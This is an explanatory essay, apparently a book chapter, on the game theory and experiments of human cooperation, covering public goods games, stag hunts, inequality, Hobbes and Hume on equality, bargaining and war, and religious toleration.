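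No two players met twice, so a punisher paid the full cost of punishing a free rider, while any improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefited somebody else. More than four in five players still punished at least once, and most punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Contributions rose over the rounds when players could punish and fell when they could not.

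Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton later found that groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not over fifty rounds, but not over ten. In the longer games, the threat of punishment was eventually enough by itself to sustain cooperation.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game with students in sixteen cities and reported the results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Players punished free riders everywhere, but in cities such as Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, many also paid to punish people who had contributed at least as much as they did. Players in Boston and Melbourne rarely did this. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

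Revenge probably explains part of this. Players could not see who had punished them, but they could guess it was one of the high contributors. Punishing contributors was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With only sixteen groups of students, these correlations cannot show what causes what. But the results show that people's willingness to punish at their own expense does not always support cooperation. As with vengeance between families, much depends on whether the people punished accept that the punishers had a right to do it.

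### Is generosity a first impulse?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people cooperate by intuition and have to think before they act selfishly. On their account, people learn in daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, so they do it by default. If they stop to think during a one-off anonymous game, they notice that cooperating there won't benefit them.

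Researchers tested whether people are inclined to cooperate by telling some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten. The hurried players contributed more. But the researchers had excluded about half the participants from the analysis for not following the timing instructions.

Excluding people who missed the ten-second deadline can make hurrying seem to increase generosity when it has no effect. Suppose generous people decide faster. The exclusion then removes many of the less generous people from the hurried group but not from the group told to wait, so the hurried group looks more generous even if hurrying changed nobody's decision. Comparing everybody as originally assigned avoids this problem.

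Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. They fixed the methods and the main analysis in advance, and Rand advised on the design. People played in groups of four, each with $4 or its local equivalent. The experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and split it equally among the four players. About two thirds of the hurried group missed the deadline. The table shows how much more of their money hurried players gave, in percentage points. The last row comes from Rand's 2016 meta-analysis and covers only studies that used time pressure.

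| | Everybody as assigned | Only those who kept to the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Rand's meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The replication's main estimate is close to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.6 to 1.9. The original study's estimate for all participants had an interval from −1.8 to 19, so it was not strong evidence. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with selection bias and no effect of time pressure. However, if time pressure affects only people who actually answer quickly, including the many who did not would make the effect look smaller.

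Later experiments have not settled whether time pressure makes people cooperate more. *Is intuition really cooperative?* used improved time limits, and excluding the people who missed them hardly changed the estimates. In its closest replication of an original experiment, hurried players gave 7.4 points more, but the interval ran from −0.2 to 15.1 and so included zero. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* found that time pressure increased cooperation in the first rounds of a repeated game, but the increase did not last.

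Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020). The experiments encouraged intuition in several ways, such as making people remember numbers while they decided. Encouraging intuition slightly increased cooperation overall, but the effect was no longer detectable without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Participants in those six may simply have guessed from the instructions what the experimenter wanted.

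The evidence for intuitive cooperation is therefore weak, but a cooperative bias does not have to be intuitive. People who have had time to think still give a good deal. On average across the replication's 21 laboratories, players gave about 61 percent of their money whether they hurried or waited. Laboratory averages ranged from just under half in Spain to more than four fifths in Hungary.

### Do players understand the game?

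A more basic objection is that many players give because they misunderstand the payoffs. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from kindness. The players divided into the same types as players with human partners do, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

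In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) told 616 participants in Switzerland that their partners were computers making random choices. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of their tokens. Average contributions to human partners started only slightly higher, at about 47 percent. The researchers also asked whether someone who wanted to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only a quarter of participants gave the correct answer, which is no, because every token contributed loses 0.6 whatever the others do.

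The experiment also supports a different explanation for the decline in contributions. In some groups, players saw only what members had contributed, and in others they saw only their own earnings. If people give less because their partners disappoint them, contributions should fall more when players can see what their partners gave. But over nine rounds they fell from 49 to 18 percent in groups that saw earnings, and only from 47 to 29 percent in groups that saw contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most players were self-interested and gradually learned that giving loses money. Of those surveyed about their motives, 54 percent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28 percent to avoid unequal outcomes.

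Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* with two experiments that gave participants more training. These participants contributed significantly more to people than to computers. The researchers suggest that those who still gave to computers were mainly following a social norm.

Two groups of critics were not persuaded. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, note that 74 percent of participants in one of the experiments still got the question about the others' contributions wrong. Some may have believed that their own choice could influence the others' choices in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that no comparison group received the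 usual, lighter training, so nobody can tell whether the extra training reduced confusion.

Other evidence suggests that confusion is only part of the explanation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group, and this had no significant effect on contributions. In the large replication, the 2,304 participants who passed both comprehension questions gave about 61 or 62 percent on average, almost exactly as much as everybody else. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite an experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered when the game restarted. This should not have happened if players had cut their contributions only because they had learned that giving loses money.

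Contributions in these games therefore probably overstate how many people knowingly give up money to help others. But some players still give when they know the payoffs, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments people gave more to other people than to machines. The share of giving that is deliberate remains uncertain. It matters because a real preference for cooperating could last, while players can correct a mistake as they gain experience.

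### Where a bias could come from

Evolution can favour helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published the rule that a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely helper and recipient are related, b is what the recipient gains and c is what the helper loses. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a cooperator loses 1 and the other party gains 2. A gene for helping at those values would not spread even among full siblings, whose r of 1/2 makes rb only equal to c, let alone among cousins, whose r is 1/8. Kinship could explain kindness to strangers only if our ancestors lived mainly among relatives and evolved to treat everybody nearby as family. But when Kim Hill and colleagues studied 32 present-day foraging societies in 2011, they found that most members of a typical camp were not close relatives.

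Reciprocity in small groups is a stronger candidate. Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that people rarely know for certain whether they will meet somebody again, and that one kind of mistake costs more than the other. The earlier figures for grim trigger illustrate this. Suppose the other party cooperates at first, and that δ is 0.8 if the relationship turns out to be a lasting one. Defecting then brings 7 instead of 10, a loss of 3. Cooperating in what turns out to be a single meeting brings 2 instead of 3, a loss of only 1. If q is the probability that the relationship will last, cooperating is better when

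3q > 1 − q, or **q > 1/4**.

Somebody who thinks a meeting will probably be the last should therefore still cooperate if the chance of another is above a quarter. Evolution could have produced people who lean this way even when an experimenter tells them that they will play only once. They would then cooperate more than is in their interest in the experiment, though the same tendency would have benefited their ancestors on average. This does not explain every case. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a one-round game in Namibian villages in which players contributed less when they were told who their partners were, although nobody could see who had given what. If people gave mainly because they might meet their partners again, knowing who those partners were should not have made them give less.

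Competition between groups could also favour cooperators. A free rider does better than a cooperator in the same group, but groups with many cooperators may win more wars or survive more famines. For a bias towards cooperation to spread this way, the advantage between groups has to outweigh the disadvantage within them, which is difficult if people often move between groups. The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that prehistoric warfare was deadly enough for this to happen, but the archaeological evidence is disputed. This explanation predicts that people will favour their own group. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 212 results, Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that they do, though the effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. People who expect members of their own group to return favours would do the same, so the finding does not show that group competition is responsible.

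Finally, people may learn the bias during their own lives. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand reported in *Habits of Virtue* (2016) that people gave more in one-off games if they had just played long repeated games, in which cooperation pays, than if they had played short ones. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* found that hurried players cooperated more even when the experimenters described the game as a competition. That also fits habit, but the replication's results are a reason not to rely much on that experiment. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people did not give more when each contribution did more good, which is easier to explain if they were following a rule of thumb than if they were weighing other people's gains.

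These explanations are compatible, because evolution could have given people a general tendency to cooperate that experience then strengthens or weakens. But they imply different limits to that tendency. People who learned it by being rewarded for cooperating may lose it where the rewards stop, while a tendency that evolved through conflict between groups may produce little cooperation with outsiders.

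### Going first in a stag hunt

A bias can matter even when cooperation is already an equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt, named after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
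| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter does best by cooperating with a partner who cooperates. If B hunts stag, A gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hare. Hunting the stag together is therefore an equilibrium. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

If A believes that B will hunt stag with probability p, A expects 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hunting stag is better when 4p > 3, or p > 3/4. Two hunters who each think the other is 70 percent likely to hunt stag will therefore both hunt hare, although both would prefer the stag and neither wishes the other harm.

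Now suppose A also values taking part in a joint hunt as much as one extra unit of payoff. A then joins when 4p + 1 > 3, so p only has to exceed 1/2. If B knows this, B has more reason to expect A to turn up and so is more likely to join too. Even a modest bias towards cooperation can therefore move both hunters from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Once each expects the other to come, self-interest is enough, so the bias does not have to survive repeated losses as it would in the prisoner's dilemma.

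People in larger groups need much more confidence in each other to cooperate. If a hunt succeeds only when all ten hunters turn up, and each decides independently, a hunter who wants a 3/4 chance of success needs each of the other nine to be about 97 percent likely to turn up.

Repeated prisoner's dilemmas have the same structure. Suppose each party chooses at the start between grim trigger and constant defection, with δ at 0.8. Two grim-trigger players expect 10 each, and two defectors expect 5 each. If the parties choose differently, the defector expects 7 and the grim-trigger player 4. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other party is more than 25 percent likely to choose it too. For any δ above 1/2, this threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, which rises to about 67 percent when δ is 0.6. Under the folk theorem, cooperation is possible in both cases, but starting it takes much more trust when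 δ is 0.6.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that players may mistake public goods games for something like a stag hunt, perhaps because such situations are more common in daily life. A player who made this mistake would contribute if they expected others to, even if they cared only about their own earnings. Outside the laboratory, this habit would help them whenever cooperating benefits them once enough people join.

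Agents in a stag hunt can cooperate without a bias toward cooperation, because other things can give them the same confidence in each other. If B can see A set out for the stag, B will follow, because it gets 4 by following and 3 by not following. A can predict this, so it has no reason to hesitate, even if neither agent is inclined to cooperate for its own sake.

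## Does cooperation need comparable power?

In the stag hunt, neither hunter can catch the stag alone, so each has a reason to treat the other well. A hunter strong enough to catch a stag alone would lose that reason, and might take the other's hares. Some philosophers have concluded that people follow shared rules only because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

### The argument from equality

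Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people are by nature roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. In his view, this equality leads to conflict. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each also knows that the other may attack, which makes it reasonable to attack first. Without a government, this leads to a war of everyone against everyone. Even the strongest cannot expect to survive such a war for long, so everyone has a reason to seek peace and to give up the freedom to attack others if the others do the same.

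In this account, equality leads people to fight and also gives them all a reason to stop. But Hobbes thought that promises bind only those who fear the consequences of breaking them, so keeping the peace requires a ruler strong enough to punish anybody. His subjects keep the rules because they are roughly equal to each other and all much weaker than the ruler.

David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promises, exists only because it is useful. Nobody would need these rules if everything were plentiful, or if people cared about strangers as much as themselves. Hume thought the rules also would not protect rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". We ought to treat such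 creatures gently, he wrote, but justice would not stop us from taking whatever they had, and they would own nothing. Society, for Hume, requires "a degree of equality". People are the stronger party in his example, but they would be the weaker party in dealing with AI systems far more powerful than themselves.

Hume thought that people already stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans were tempted to "imagine" themselves equally far above American Indians, and abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were mistaken. He added that men in many countries held women in something like slavery, and were strong enough to continue as long as they stayed united. But he thought women could usually break up this alliance and win a share of society's rights. So a physically weaker group can still have power, especially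 if the stronger side is divided.

The strong may also need the weak. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume observed that a person alone has many needs and little strength, and that people make up for this by working together. A landowner who could beat any of his labourers in a fight still needs them to bring in the harvest.

David Gauthier made the argument more precise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that moral rules are the limits self-interested people would accept in a rational bargain, because everyone gains when everyone keeps them. He thought this works only among parties whose abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. He accepted that his theory gives a party no reason to refrain from coercing another if it would gain most by doing so.

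He did argue that a bargain reached under coercion is unstable. In one of his stories, slaveholders realise how much they spend on forcing people to work, so they free their slaves and expect them to keep serving in return for better treatment. But the slaves had accepted those terms only under threat of the whip, so once freed they have no reason to continue. The story is most persuasive when coercion is expensive, because masters who could coerce people at almost no cost would have little reason to free them.

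Critics object that this kind of theory leaves the weakest without justice. Gauthier himself accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), and Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), reject such theories for this reason, arguing that people have a claim to justice even if they have nothing to offer. A defender could reply that self-interested people would agree to protect those who become disabled, since it could happen to anybody, but this gives them no reason to protect people disabled from birth, because they already know they were not.

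The objection concerns what the strong owe the weak, so someone could accept it and still expect the strong to behave badly. In practice, their behaviour is mixed. Many societies spend heavily on people who can never repay or threaten them, and outlaw cruelty to pets, but also slaughter billions of farm animals a year. Compassion can therefore protect the powerless, as Hume allowed, but it protects some much better than others.

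### Equality that people enforce

Hobbes's remark about the weak joining forces describes something anthropologists have observed. Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that many foraging bands are egalitarian because their members work to keep them that way. If a man becomes domineering, the others gossip about him, ridicule him or ignore his orders. If he persists, they may move away, expel him or, occasionally, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

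The band may act long before anyone becomes a tyrant. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari, reported that they insulted a hunter's kill as thin and worthless, however large it was. One man explained that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so the others make fun of his meat to keep him humble. Weapons also help equalise power, since a man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man from hiding.

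In many of the societies Boehm describes, the equality was mainly among adult men. Some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had nobles and slaves. It is also uncertain how well recent foragers represent prehistoric ones.

If Boehm is even partly right, though, comparable power can be a result of cooperation as well as a cause of it. The people who restrain a bully must already be able to act together. They also face a social dilemma, because each would prefer that someone else take the risk of confronting him. Gossip may help, since it carries little risk and lets people find out whether others agree before anybody acts.

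### How much inequality can repeated games bear?

The grim-trigger calculation in the first section was for two equal parties. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what happens when players differ in how much they have and in how much good their contributions do.

In each round, player i receives an income eᵢ, called an endowment, and can put any part of it into a common pot. The game multiplies i's contribution by a number rᵢ, i's productivity, and divides the result equally among all n players. Each rᵢ is greater than 1 but less than n, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. A player who contributes everything gives up eᵢ and gets back rᵢeᵢ/n, at a net cost of

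Cᵢ = (1 − rᵢ/n) eᵢ.

If the others contribute everything, player i's share of what they produce is

Bᵢ = (1/n) Σ rⱼeⱼ, summed over every player j except i.

Now suppose that everybody plays grim trigger. Player i earns eᵢ + Bᵢ − Cᵢ a round by cooperating. By defecting, i earns eᵢ + Bᵢ in this round and only eᵢ in each later one. Defecting therefore gains Cᵢ once and loses Bᵢ − Cᵢ in every later round. Since the players can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, cooperating is at least as good when

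δ/(1 − δ) × (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) ≥ Cᵢ.

Multiplying by 1 − δ and cancelling gives **δBᵢ ≥ Cᵢ**. For every player with an endowment, the benefit from the others' contributions, times the chance of another round, must be at least the player's net cost of contributing. Hauser and colleagues prove that if grim trigger cannot sustain full contributions, no other strategy can.

If two players share 100 tokens a round and both have a productivity of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 to each player, so its contributor loses 0.2 on balance. With 50 tokens each, C is 10 and B is 40, and the threshold for δ is 10/40, or 0.25.

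If one player has 75 tokens and the other 25, the richer player's cost rises to 15 and the benefit from the other's contribution falls to 20, so the threshold is now 15/20, or 0.75. The poorer player would cooperate even at a δ below 0.1, but that doesn't help if the richer one refuses. At 80 and 20, the richer player's cost and benefit are both 16, so no δ below 1 is enough. The richer player would get 80 tokens a round from full cooperation and could keep the same 80 by contributing nothing, so the poorer player has no way to deter defection.

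However, this result concerns full cooperation, in which both players contribute everything. If players with 80 and 20 tokens contribute 20 each, the richer ends each round with 92 tokens and the poorer with 32, so both do better than if neither contributed. Each loses 4 tokens by contributing and gains 16 from the other's contribution, so the threshold is back at 0.25. Together they earn 124 tokens, compared with 160 under full contributions. Inequality in this game therefore rules out full cooperation but still allows partial cooperation.

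### When the stronger player should have more

Unequal endowments can sometimes support cooperation better than equal ones. Suppose the first player's productivity is 1.9 and the second's is 1.3. The first player loses a net 0.05 for each token contributed, while the second loses 0.35, so the second is much more tempted to defect. Moving tokens from the second player to the first reduces what the second can gain by defecting and increases what the second would lose if cooperation ended.

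With 50 tokens each, the second, less productive player has a cost of 17.5 and a benefit of 47.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.37. If the first player has 75 tokens and the second has 25, the second player's cost is 8.75 and benefit is 71.25, so that player's threshold falls to about 0.12. The first player's threshold is now the higher of the two, at about 0.23, but it is still below 0.37. If the second player has the 75 tokens instead, that player's cost is 26.25 and benefit is only 23.75, so full cooperation is impossible at any δ.

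The lowest possible threshold is where both players are equally tempted. For two players, this happens when

e₁/e₂ = √[ r₂(2 − r₂) / r₁(2 − r₁) ].

With these productivities the ratio is about 2.2, or 69 tokens to 31, and the threshold is about 0.17.

The calculation therefore requires each player to have enough influence over the other to outweigh the other's temptation, which is not quite the same as comparable power. A player whose temptation is small does not need much restraining. With endowments of 75 and 25, the more productive player can give or withhold 71.25 tokens a round, and the other only 16.25. With equal endowments, the figures are much closer, at 47.5 and 32.5, yet full cooperation is harder to sustain.

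Hauser and colleagues tested five versions of the two-player game with 436 people recruited online. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, then had a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round. The thresholds in the table follow from the condition above.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Total if both give everything | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 160 | 0.25 |
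| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 160 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 160 | 0.37 |
| Aligned: more productive player is richer | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 175 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned: less productive player is richer | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 145 | None below 1 |

In the three versions with thresholds below 0.5, both players gave everything in more than half of the rounds. Pairs in the aligned version generated the largest surplus. The richer players in that version usually contributed the same share of their tokens as their partners, even though this meant giving three times as many.

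Contributions were lower and more scattered in the other two versions. With unequal endowments alone, they also declined over time. In the misaligned version, richer players often gave only as many tokens as their partners did, a limited bargain that remains possible when full cooperation isn't. In about an eighth of the rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer player also gave 25.

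Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, extended the theory to groups of any size. They found that more productive players should always hold more, but that maximizing total output takes more inequality than keeping cooperation possible at the lowest δ. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is possible at the lowest δ when the first player holds about 69 of the 100 tokens. At a δ of 0.5, the pair produces most when that player holds about 87. At that split, any further inequality or any fall in δ would end full cooperation.

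A group can also produce the most by leaving somebody out. In a simulation by Hübner and colleagues with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the group earned most when the least productive player had no endowment. That player still received a third of the pot, but only because the rules of the game guaranteed it. A real group might not share the pot equally with somebody who had nothing to contribute or withhold.

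### Does inequality itself put people off?

Unequal rewards might undermine cooperation because people resent them, even when everybody gains. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, separated resentment from self-interest in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 770 students. Mutual cooperation paid both players 9 points in one version, both players 6 in another, and one player 9 and the other 6 in a third. In all three versions, a lone defector got 10 and their partner got nothing, while mutual defection paid 3 each. By the formula in the first section, players who get 9 from cooperation should cooperate if δ is at least 0.14, and players who get 6 should cooperate if δ is at least 0.57.

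When δ was 0.8, 70 percent of first-round choices were cooperative in the game that paid both players 9, 34 percent in the game that paid both 6, and 32 percent in the unequal game, which paid one player 9 and the other 6. The last two rates were almost the same, whereas resentment of the inequality should have made the rate in the unequal game lower. The weaker incentive of the player who got 6 seems to have limited cooperation by both players. When players swapped roles every round, so that each got 9 half the time, cooperation rose to 50 percent.

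*Do Economic Inequalities Affect Long-Run Cooperation & Prosperity?* (Camera, Deck and Porter, 2017) found a different result among strangers. In each round, a coin flip decided which member of a pair could give up 6 points so that the other would get 25 instead of 4. By luck, some people had more chances to receive help than others. Those who had been unlucky helped less, even though past luck did not affect their future prospects and so should not have affected their choices. When donors could see their partners' past luck, they helped the luckier ones less, and overall cooperation fell.

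Inequality can also make it harder to agree on who should contribute what. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, gave 558 people a game in which both members of a pair earned a reward if their combined contributions reached a target. About 90 percent of pairs succeeded when the players were equal, and about as many did when only their productivities differed. Pairs given unequal numbers of tokens succeeded less often. Most people said afterwards that it was fairest for both players to give the same share of what they had. But only about a quarter of the unequal pairs settled on this, and in many others the richer player gave the same number of tokens as the poorer one. People can each follow a reasonable rule and still fail to reach a deal, as with the proposers and responders in the ultimatum game.

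### Bosses and kings

Players in these games act at the same time and can only give or withhold. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied games in which one player acts last and has more power than the rest. A boss sees what the others have contributed before deciding what to give. A king can also take what the others have contributed. Each game lasted one round, so a selfish king would take everything, and the others, expecting this, would contribute nothing.

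*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (2013), which the researchers wrote with Vjollca Sadiraj, compared games in which players built up a common fund with games in which they could take from an existing one. The possible payoffs were the same. When all players had equal power and moved at the same time, groups did about equally well in both kinds of game. When power was unequal, groups wasted significantly more in a game where players took from an existing fund than in the matching game where they built one up.

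Since the payoffs were the same, power alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to reciprocity, because people react differently to someone who takes from them than to someone who fails to give. The experiment does not show how a king would treat people he expected to meet again, since nobody could punish him or refuse to contribute in a later round. Other researchers have since had LLMs play these roles.

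### Bargains between the strong and the weak

Hobbes compared rulers, who have no government above them, to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a large difference in power need not make states especially likely to fight, as it should if cooperation needed comparable power.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A would win all of it in a war with probability p, and war would cost each side 10. A expects 100p − 10 from fighting and B expects 100(1 − p) − 10. These add up to 80, but the states have 100 to divide if they don't fight. Any division that gives A between 100p − 10 and 100p + 10 is therefore at least as good for both as war, as long as neither side's share exceeds 100. A's share can be anywhere from 40 to 60 if the odds are even, and from 80 to 100 if A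 has a nine in ten chance of winning.

Such a deal exists at any ratio of power. The ratio affects how much each side gets, so the weaker side may get very little. If B had no chance of winning a war but could still make A lose 10 in it, A would do better to concede a little less than 10 than to fight. Hume's creatures could not inflict even this loss, so nobody would have a selfish reason to offer them anything. The bargaining theory is consistent with Hume's view of the powerless, but it implies that a weaker side can get a deal without a good chance of winning, as long as it can inflict losses in a war.

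Fearon argues that states still fight partly because they disagree about the odds. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Such disagreements can arise because each side may know things about its own army that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate its strength. They may be more dangerous between near-equals, because both sides can plausibly expect to win. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Stuart Bremer studied pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. This doesn't show that the weaker states were treated well, since they may have avoided war by giving in to demands.

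### When power is about to shift

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. Fearon, and later Robert Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that this can cause war even when both sides know exactly what each side's odds of winning are.

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide in each of three periods. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from that period on. A has an even chance of winning now, but only a one in ten chance from the second period. Fighting now is worth 140 to A, since an even chance of winning all 300 is worth 150 and the war takes away 10.

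To keep the peace, B can offer A at most the 100 available in the first period. After that, a war over the remaining 200 would be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to A, so B would need to offer A only 10. Peace would then bring A 110 in total, which is less than A would get by fighting now. Even if B gave A everything it saved by avoiding a later war, A would get only 130.

Both sides would do better by dividing each period's 100 equally, which would give each a total of 150 instead of the 140 they expect from war. But A could not trust B to keep that bargain, because after the first period B would get 100 by keeping it and 170 by fighting.

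The danger of war comes from a shift in power that is large compared with the cost of fighting and with what the declining side can receive in advance. The weaker side's low odds are not enough to cause war. If A's chance of winning had been one in ten from the beginning, fighting would have been worth only 20 to A, and a division of 10 to A and 90 to B in every period would have satisfied both sides. A small decline in A's chance would not have caused war either. If A received the full 100 in the first period, it would keep the peace as long as its later chance of winning was at least one in four, even if B then offered as little as it could.

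This can also explain why civil wars are hard to settle. Rebels who hand over their weapons give up the power that made the government offer them a deal. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter found that negotiations between 1940 and 1990 succeeded much more often when an outside power guaranteed the rebels' safety. The guarantee gave the government a reason to keep its word even after the rebels had disarmed and the two sides were no longer equal in power.

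### The ruler who spares his subjects

A ruler may have a reason for restraint even when nobody can resist him or protect his subjects. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) by comparing bandits who roam with a bandit who settles down and rules one territory. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce little. A stationary bandit gains by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to produce more, and he can tax it.

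For example, suppose that people would produce 100 units without taxes and that output falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 90 percent then raises only 9 units, while a tax of 50 percent raises 25, which is the most the ruler can collect. Because he takes half of any extra output, he also gains from spending on roads and on keeping out other bandits, as long as each additional unit spent raises output by more than two. His subjects would like him to keep spending until the last unit raised output by just one, but they are still better off than under the roving bandits.

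This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose he can either seize everything for 100 or collect 20 a year in taxes for as long as he rules. If δ is his chance of keeping power each year, he can expect to collect 20/(1 − δ) in taxes, so he should spare his subjects' property only if δ is at least 0.8. Olson noted that even an absolute ruler may confiscate property when he fears losing power, which is one reason subjects may prefer a secure dynasty.

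The subjects in this story have some power in the sense used here. They cannot overthrow the ruler, but his income depends on their work, and they work less if he takes too much. This gives him a reason to protect them only as far as it keeps them productive. He has no such reason to spare people too old or ill to work, or anyone whose work he can replace more cheaply.

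## How can people with opposed values keep common rules?

Olson's ruler spares his subjects because he lives off their work. Groups that want to impose their religion or way of life on each other may lack even that reason for restraint. They can still live in peace under a pluralistic norm, a common rule that people with opposed values can each accept without giving up those values. Religious toleration, the standard example, requires each group to leave the other alone, but not to think better of the other's beliefs.

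### A game of toleration

Suppose two religious groups, A and B, share a country. In each period, each group either tolerates the other or tries to impose its own code. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B tolerates | B imposes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tolerates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A imposes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single period both groups impose their codes and end up in open conflict. If they expect to keep sharing the country, each can threaten to answer intolerance with permanent conflict. By the formula in the first section, toleration is then an equilibrium if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. Neighbouring groups usually expect to remain neighbours, so they should often meet this condition.

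The condition is harder to meet if one group is stronger. If the stronger group gets 2 per period from conflict, its threshold rises to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. If it gets 3 from conflict, as much as from toleration, it gains 1 by imposing its code now and loses nothing later, so toleration on equal terms cannot last at any δ below 1.

The weaker group may still be able to buy peace. Suppose it pays the stronger group a tax of 1 unit in every period of toleration, so that peace is worth 4 a period to the stronger group and 2 to the weaker. The stronger group could get 5 for one period by taking the tax and imposing its code anyway, but it would get only 3 a period after that, so it keeps the peace if δ is at least 1/2. The weaker group could get 4 for one period by withholding the tax and imposing its own code, but it would get only 1 a period after that, so it keeps the peace if δ is at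 least 2/3.

These payoffs describe groups that dislike each other's beliefs but care more about safety and trade. A group that believes living beside heretics is a sin might value mutual toleration at less than 1. It would then prefer fighting to peace, so the threat of conflict could not restrain it.

### Settling on one rule

Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium of this game, and the folk theorem implies that there are many others. Even groups that want peace have to agree on its terms, such as where each group may build and on whose holidays the shops close.

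The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how people settle on common rules without a central authority. A convention is a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the right, that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well. People can often find a convention without discussing it, because one option stands out or they have followed it before.

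Economist Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) models which conventions last. People in the model usually choose the best reply to a sample of what others did recently, but occasionally make a mistake or experiment. Enough mistakes close together can shift a population from one convention to another. In simple games with two possible conventions, the population spends most of its time, over the long run, in whichever one is harder to upset, even if the other would be better for everybody.

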